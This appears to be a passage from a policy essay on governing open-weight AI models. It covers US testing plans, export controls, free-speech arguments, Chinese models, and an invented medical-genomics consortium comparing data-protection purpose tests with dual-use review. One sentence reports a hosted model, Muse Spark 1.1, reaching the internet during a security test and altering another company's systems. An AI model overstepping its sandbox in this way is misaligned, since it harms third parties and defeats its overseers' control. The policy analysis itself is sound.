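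Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. The letter also defended distillation as a widely used way to improve and evaluate models, which surprised Willison.

Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in a separate post on its website and denied that it had ever advocated a ban. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like Anthropic from competition but wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

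Critics suspected a commercial motive. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, was among those who warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep competitors out, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The article presents OpenAI and Anthropic as allies seeking more scrutiny of open models, yet OpenAI signed the industry letter days later. Closed developers would gain if testing made open releases slower or more expensive. That is a good reason for someone else to design the tests, but it doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

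On 4 August White House officials described a new testing framework to the leading AI companies. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, it grew out of a June executive order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. The framework asks developers to submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, the *Wall Street Journal* reported (Ramkumar 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). It exempts open models from American companies, according to both the *Journal* and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Submission is voluntary, but executives told the *Journal* that not submitting would be risky. Xinhua reported that open models might still face review later if their abilities increased sharply.

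The exemption is hard to justify on the basis of risk. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If both versions were capable enough to need review, the exemption would cover Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta couldn't recall once its weights were published.

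The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous sources. By mid-October the government had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a more limited response that combines bans on government purchases, support for American open models and technical measures against distillation.

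### Free release, testing, restriction or a safe harbour

Supporters of free release argue that open weights spread useful tools widely, while restrictions mostly burden people who obey the law. A university can examine an open model for flaws, and an open model doesn't disappear overnight the way Fable did. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a healthy mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can reach as many people as possible.

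This argument is strongest where defenders can use a model as quickly as attackers can. Software companies often can, because the same model that finds a flaw can help fix it. But Amodei fears that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

Amodei and MacCarthy would have developers test capable models before release, whether or not they intend to publish the weights. The industry proposals Amodei endorses would exempt weaker models from start-ups and universities. Opponents object that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy replies that users can defeat the safeguards on closed models too. That is true, but MacCarthy overlooks that a closed model's host can notice and respond. The better answer is for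 testers to remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Testing achieves little if a developer can ignore a bad result. A narrow restriction would let developers publish everything except models with specified dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help to someone making a pandemic virus. NTIA expected targeted restrictions to cost less than broad ones. Just Security likewise favors decisions about individual models over export controls on open models. Such controls would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the main benefit of openness. A narrow restriction seems to fit marginal risk best, since most open models add little risk. But the line is hard to draw. Ramkumar's sources already expected companies and the White House to disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means, and a line drawn with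 one benchmark will miss dangers the benchmark doesn't measure.

A legal safe harbour would reward careful developers. If a developer ran agreed tests and published the results, nobody could sue it over what strangers later did with the weights. This would help small developers most, because they can't foresee every use and might not survive a single lawsuit. A similar protection could cover companies that host other people's models. Some of these hosts have reason to worry now that Washington is discussing liability for hosting Chinese models. But a developer could run the tests, learn that its model was dangerous, and publish it anyway, so the protection should end once a developer knows of a serious risk. NTIA's report cites a related 2024 proposal, by Longpre and others, for a safe harbour for people who test models. Their testing could produce some of the evidence that is now missing.

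### Whether publishing weights is speech

A law against publishing weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Some American courts have held that source code is protected expression, notably in *Bernstein v. United States*, a case about publishing encryption software. Several organisations told NTIA that weights deserve similar protection. One of them, the Abundance Institute, argued that weights, like compiled software, communicate information to a computer. But the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

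Programmers can read source code to learn how somebody solved a problem, but nobody reads billions of weights this way. The lack of a human author, which made Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers weights, also seems to weaken the free speech claim. But researchers learn from published weights, and sharing them is an ordinary part of scientific work.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. American courts have generally insisted on clear criteria, fast decisions and prompt review by a judge when a government requires a licence to speak. Developers would benefit from these rules even if weights turned out not to be speech. The June directive, with its secret letter and missing reasons, shows how officials may act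 without such rules.

### Chinese models and the limits of American restrictions

The most common practical objection to restricting open weights is that Chinese models would replace American ones. Just Security notes that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and that many can't afford to depend on expensive closed ones. If American developers stopped publishing, these users would probably turn to Chinese models, and the United States would lose influence without slowing Chinese progress.

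Chinese companies could meet the demand, since they already publish the strongest open models. Government policy has also encouraged them, with the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calling for support for open-source communities. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude companies that develop models without offering such a service. A company that only posts weights online therefore seems to face fewer duties under these rules than one that runs a chatbot.

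Chinese companies might not publish a model that could help someone start a pandemic, and their government might not let them. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. MacCarthy hoped that cooperation could start with talks on AI safety due to begin in September 2026. The objection is therefore much stronger against a broad American restriction than against a narrow one on capabilities that both governments fear.

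Countries that rely on open models also have no guarantee that developers will keep publishing them. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* considers how an end to these releases would affect AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI under its own control.

### Control after publication

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints, which are services that many users need and few companies provide. Examples include websites that host the files, such as Hugging Face, and cloud companies that rent out the computers to run them, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

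MacCarthy would have the government order such companies to drop any open model that failed its safety tests. People who already had copies would keep them, but ordinary businesses would stop using the model, and newcomers would have to look for it on the kind of site that sells stolen credit cards. The order should work best for the largest models, which need more computing power than most people own, but would do little about a small image generator that runs on a home computer. A cloud company would also have to find out which models its customers run, and some customers rent computers to keep their work private. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights at all.

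The government has started to regulate computing services, but mainly to limit China's access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced new controls on 15 November that took effect four days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. This could make it harder for Moonshot to train its next model on rented chips abroad. The rule does not affect an American who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and runs it in a local data centre.

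The withdrawn rule of January 2025 also gave American cloud companies warning signs to look for when they trained an advanced model for the local subsidiary of a foreign company and then handed over the weights. Officials could revive that idea without restricting publication, since it applies before the customer has the weights.

Developers of hosted models can also make them harder to copy. After Anthropic reported industrial-scale distillation of Claude in October 2026, it stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, according to Zhou, because such changes had helped them extract the model's reasoning. These defences may delay the next open model, but they do not affect models that people have already downloaded.

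## Purpose tests and dual-use review applied to the same release

Data protection law and pathogen policy seldom apply to the same project, so this section compares them using an invented example. Two European universities and one American university form a consortium to train a model on hospital records and pathogen genomes. The European universities run hospitals that have treated 300,000 people for serious infections. For 40,000 of those patients, a laboratory also sequenced the bacterium or virus responsible. The American university contributes an NIH grant. Given a patient's record and a pathogen's genome, the model predicts how ill the patient will become and which drugs will work. The consortium plans to publish the weights so that any hospital can use them.

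### The compatible-use test

The hospitals collected the records to treat people, so training a model on them is a new purpose. Before the European universities copy any records into the training set, they must decide whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. They make this decision themselves, knowing what they told patients, what the records contain and what they want the model to do.

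Under present rules, the universities would probably pass the purpose test without considering the five factors. An ethics committee has approved the project and the consortium will publish its findings, so it should count as scientific research, which the GDPR treats as compatible with the original purpose. The universities still need a legal basis, a specific ground for using health data, and safeguards such as replacing names with codes.

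Deciding whether to publish the weights is harder. If someone could extract patients' details from the model, the weights would be personal data, and posting them online would expose those details to everyone. The pathogen genomes make extraction more likely because laboratories often deposit genomes in public databases, and a strain may have infected only one patient in the records. Someone who gave that strain's genome to the model might learn about that patient's illness.

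The consortium would have to test the model against such attacks and document the results. If it could show that the likelihood of success was insignificant, it could publish the weights, and the GDPR would no longer apply to them. Otherwise it would have to retrain the model or offer it only to approved researchers. A data protection authority could reject the consortium's conclusion, but probably only after people had downloaded the weights.

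### Dual-use review

At the American university, the lead researcher first decides whether the project could make a pathogen more dangerous, and attests to the answer before applying for the grant. The model doesn't exist yet, so the researcher has to judge mainly from the research plan. U.S. Government policy directs researchers to consider informational and "epistemic" risks as well as biological ones, so a conscientious researcher might point out that the weights could help someone design a drug-resistant strain. But the policy exempts purely computational research from its ban, and apparently from review, so NIH could fund the training without consulting the review panel. NIH would still have to check who the European partners were and whether their universities met American safety standards.

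Nobody would examine the finished model, because the policy has no step for publishing weights. The ban would apply only if the team later asked NIH to fund a dangerous experiment based on the model's predictions.

Neither review addresses the hazard of combining the two kinds of data. Linking the genomes to hospital records shows which mutations make people sicker or stop their treatment from working. Bloomfield and colleagues would probably put such data on human viruses at BDL-3, the second-highest of their proposed levels, and keep models trained on the data in a secure environment. Their draft levels don't cover bacteria, though, so much of the consortium's data would remain open. Replacing patients' names with codes doesn't reduce this hazard, because the mutations stay linked to their effects. Removing the viral data would make the model less dangerous but do little for the privacy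 of the remaining patients.

### Triage, insurance and sewage

The consortium concludes that the weights are anonymous and publishes them. A hospital elsewhere in Europe then uses the model to decide which patients with infections a doctor should see first. The consortium planned this use, and neither purpose tests nor dual-use review prevents it. The GDPR protects the new patients' records but doesn't prevent this use of the weights, and dual-use review doesn't prevent it because triage doesn't alter a pathogen.

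The main danger is that the model could be wrong about this hospital's patients. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, contrast work on a model's general properties with traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that setting includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. For triage, it would include the local bacteria, the patients' ages and the staff available. The AI Act treats emergency triage as high-risk, so its rules should require some of this work, but not until December 2027.

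Next, a health insurer runs the model on its customers' files and raises premiums for those likely to become seriously ill. The consortium never mentioned insurance, but anyone who had followed the dispute over UK Biobank could have predicted this use. If the insurer collected the files to pay claims, it must apply the compatible-use test before using them to set premiums, and would struggle to pass. The test protects the insurer's customers, but the patients whose records trained the model have no say because the weights are anonymous. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal would catch this use earlier by binding the insurer to the model's medical purpose. Dual-use review does not apply to this kind of use.

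Nobody in the consortium had thought of the last use. A pathogen's genome can indicate where it has been circulating, and the hospital records include patients' countries of birth. An immigration authority adapts the model to predict from a genome who is likely to carry the pathogen. It then runs the model on pathogen genomes found in sewage from apartment buildings to guess which buildings house recent arrivals from certain countries, and sends inspectors there. The consortium had tested how well the model predicted illness, but not what it revealed about groups of people.

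Data protection law might not help at first, because sewage from 200 residents may not be information about an identifiable person. The authority could then argue that it had no personal data to reuse. Dual-use reviewers wouldn't have caught this use even if they had examined the model, because they look for more dangerous pathogens. *Mind the Gap* (2024) criticises AI policy for a similar omission, arguing that the focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has narrowed the debate, and that personal information in commercial models can also help armed forces with surveillance and targeting.

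The consortium meant well throughout, but its good intentions would not have helped the people in those buildings. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, argues that focusing on researchers' intentions overlooks the harms that arise when others repurpose their work.

| | Compatible-use test | American dual-use review |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new purpose for personal data | Research that could make a biological agent more dangerous |
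| Decision-maker | The organisation that wants to reuse the data | The researcher and university, then the funding agency, advised by a panel on risky projects |
| Timing | Before each new use | Before funding, with a duty to stop if the work becomes dangerous |
| Reach | Personal data, including any in the weights | Mainly federally funded laboratory work |
| Remedy | Fines and orders to erase data | Refusal or loss of funding |

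Purpose tests and dual-use review both require people to reconsider when circumstances change, which is a considerable strength. But under purpose tests that duty applies to personal data, and under dual-use review it applies to a research project, so neither covers anonymous weights that have left the project.

### The argument from unforeseeability

A sceptic could take the sewage case as evidence that upstream governance must fail:

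1. A rule that applies at release must name the uses it governs.
2. Nobody can know those uses at release.
3. Therefore no such rule can work.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) come close to this view in *AI safety is not a model property*, although they are writing mostly about safeguards built into models. They argue that a model lacks the context to recognise misuse. A phishing email is an ordinary email that leads to a malicious web page, and the model that drafts the email never receives the page, so the only way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. The consortium's model also lacks the context it would need. A doctor and an insurer would give it the same record and get the same prediction, so it couldn't refuse one without refusing the other.

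Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where the harm occurs, as with email scanners. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of dual use in language technology, describes a similar view, that regulators should forbid the misuse of research instead of whole lines of research. This makes sense for insurance, where the companies are few and already regulated, but it helps less when the misuser is a government. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says rules on use may be insufficient partly because governments are likely to be the ones using models for censorship or war.

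**Must a rule name uses?** Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions to their claim. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and a model that reproduces copyrighted text it has memorised is a problem in any setting. They originally included sexual images made without consent, but withdrew the example because a model can't detect whether the person consented. A patient's record extracted from the weights seems to be another exception. The consortium can test for this leak before release without knowing how the model will be used.

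Other rules don't need a list of uses either. A capability rule would require the consortium to test whether its model can design drug-resistant strains. A rule on data content would restrict the records that link mutations to their effects. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such measures help much in biology, because information about pathogens is already available and the hard part is the laboratory work. Their argument is stronger for a chatbot that repeats published facts than for a model that proposes new sequences, such as Evo 2, which scientists have already used to design working viruses that infect bacteria.

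Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends regulating large AI developers instead of models or uses, as American law does with financial companies whose risky products change quickly. This avoids having to define the product, but it would not cover three universities with a research grant.

These rules still depend on lists. Testers have to decide which capabilities are dangerous, and a data board has to decide which traits of a virus matter. This is why neither a capability test for resistant strains nor a control on viral data would have prevented the sewage inspections.

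Controlled access, by contrast, lets a committee judge each use when someone proposes it. The immigration authority would have had to explain its project, and the committee could have refused. But every hospital would have had to apply too, so the consortium would have lost much of what it wanted from open release.

A duty to react also allows for uses that nobody foresaw. *Foundational Challenges* suggests that regulators might need powers to intervene quickly when someone discovers a harmful new use. Regulators could order a website to remove the consortium's model or forbid public bodies to run it on sewage. Such a duty would work much better on a hosted model than on downloaded copies.

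**Are the uses unknowable?** The consortium could not have predicted sewage inspections in detail, but it could have predicted that someone would use a model trained on detailed records to make inferences about people for non-medical purposes, such as insurance pricing or immigration control. Even without foreseeing the inspections, it could have dropped country of birth from the training data or asked testers to find out what the model revealed about groups.

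Foresight of this kind is useful only if it is specific enough to change a decision. The warning "somebody may misuse the model" covers every possible harm but gives the consortium nothing to act on, whereas "somebody may infer where patients come from" suggests removing a column. The more general the model, the harder it is to find a description between these extremes, because people can use a language model to cause harm in so many ways.

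If some uses are unknowable, rules at release will miss some of them, but the rules can still be useful. A rule that prevented the insurer's use but not the immigration authority's would be worth having if it imposed little burden. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) assume that release decisions always rest on imperfect information. They recommend "precautionary friction", such as staged release, for models that might pose unusual risks. The consortium could have started with ten hospitals and seen what they did with the model. This might not have revealed the sewage use, since hospitals have no interest in immigration control, but it would probably have shown whether the model worked for triage.

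The argument therefore succeeds against a rule that is only a list of permitted or forbidden uses, applied once at release, but not against upstream governance in general. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly concludes that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* finds many of the criticisms of model-centred rules compelling but leaves the debate open.

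### Whether AI should borrow dual-use review

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) draw the opposite conclusion from the same lack of knowledge about later uses. They argue that because a powerful language model may have harmful uses nobody has foreseen, research on such models should count as dual-use research of concern. They would apply the label only where there is potential for harm on a large scale, and note that nobody blames a knife manufacturer for a stabbing.

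They adapt the seven effects from American pathogen policy to AI. Disrupting immunity becomes outpacing the tools that detect machine-written text, a wider host range becomes a fall in cost that lets more people misuse a model, and a more susceptible population becomes a society that relies on AI for its information. These comparisons are loose and make the categories much less selective. In biology, the seven effects apply to a small share of experiments, but almost any cheap and popular language model would meet the criteria about cost and reliance, so a reviewer would learn little from applying them.

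Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge other difficulties. Dual-use review weighs risks against benefits, but developers build general models without a specific purpose, so the benefits are hard to specify. Under earlier American guidance, biologists were supposed to consider harms that were "highly unlikely but still credible" across 14 categories of damage, which proved hard to put into practice. Most companies that build language models don't depend on government grants, so the threat of losing one means little to them. Much of the label's remaining value is symbolic, because it would show that politicians take the technology seriously. Their practical recommendations, such as testing models for abuse and publishing the results, could be followed without the label.

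They also object to making researchers responsible for everything their models might ever do, and would divide responsibility among those who choose the data, build the model, sell it and use it. In the invented example, the consortium would be responsible for leaving country of birth in the records, and the immigration authority for what it did with the model.

Some supporters of early review want a broader process than the American one. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues that checks should start early in the research, with checklists and specialised ethics committees, because AI is so hard to govern later. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends assessing a biological model's capabilities, its intended applications and safer alternatives before research begins, and reviewing them throughout. It cites interviews with 130 people in research,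 government, industry and policy, 74% of whom wanted clearer standards. An ethics committee already reviews the consortium's treatment of patients, so asking it to consider later uses would add little paperwork, but its members would need expertise in biosecurity. Bloomfield and colleagues complain that such committees already have to judge the drawbacks and benefits of studies far outside their fields.

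In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn against borrowing rules for publishing research from another field. In 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing the full weights of its language model GPT-2 and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on computer security, arguing for openness because defenders need to study a threat. Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides borrowed too readily. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a company can fix it within weeks and send the repair to every user. Publishing research on a biological virus may not help in the same way, because some viruses have no vaccine however much scientists know about them.

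Shevlane and Dafoe propose asking whether attackers could get the knowledge anyway, whether they could use it, and whether defenders have an affordable remedy. For the consortium's model, the answers depend on what it predicts. If it predicts that an antibiotic will fail, a doctor can switch to another the same day. If it predicts how a bacterium could resist every antibiotic, publication helps an attacker immediately, and defenders may wait years for a new drug. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another team would soon publish the same thing. They tell researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Asking this avoids the weakness of marginal risk as a test for a long series of releases.

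AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the nuclear analogy because AI is a general-purpose technology, and warns that the analogy raises false hopes of controlling the spread of models. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also find it a poor fit, since uranium is scarce and inspectors can monitor it, while a small group can copy a language model. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, reserves the nuclear approach for dangerous AI that requires substantial resources and physical assets that officials can monitor. For accessible AI that may pose great risks, Vermeer suggests looking to the governance of genetic engineering.

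The consortium's model belongs in that last group, and the analogy with pathogen research is unusually close because the possible harm is biological. Reviewers could ask whether its weights would help someone make a more dangerous pathogen, just as they could ask about an experiment. For a general language model, they would first have to agree on which of many unrelated harms to look for.

Bloomfield and colleagues take their levels of hazard from the debate about pathogens and their secure environments from the protection of medical records. They also want to avoid the delays of NIH's privacy rules, under which committees can take months to decide who may use genetic data and scientists find it hard to appeal. Their proposed board would be independent of NIH, because they want an arbiter "neither adversarial to scientists nor made up of their patrons". Under present rules, the consortium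 would decide for itself whether its weights were anonymous, without anyone having to assess their danger.
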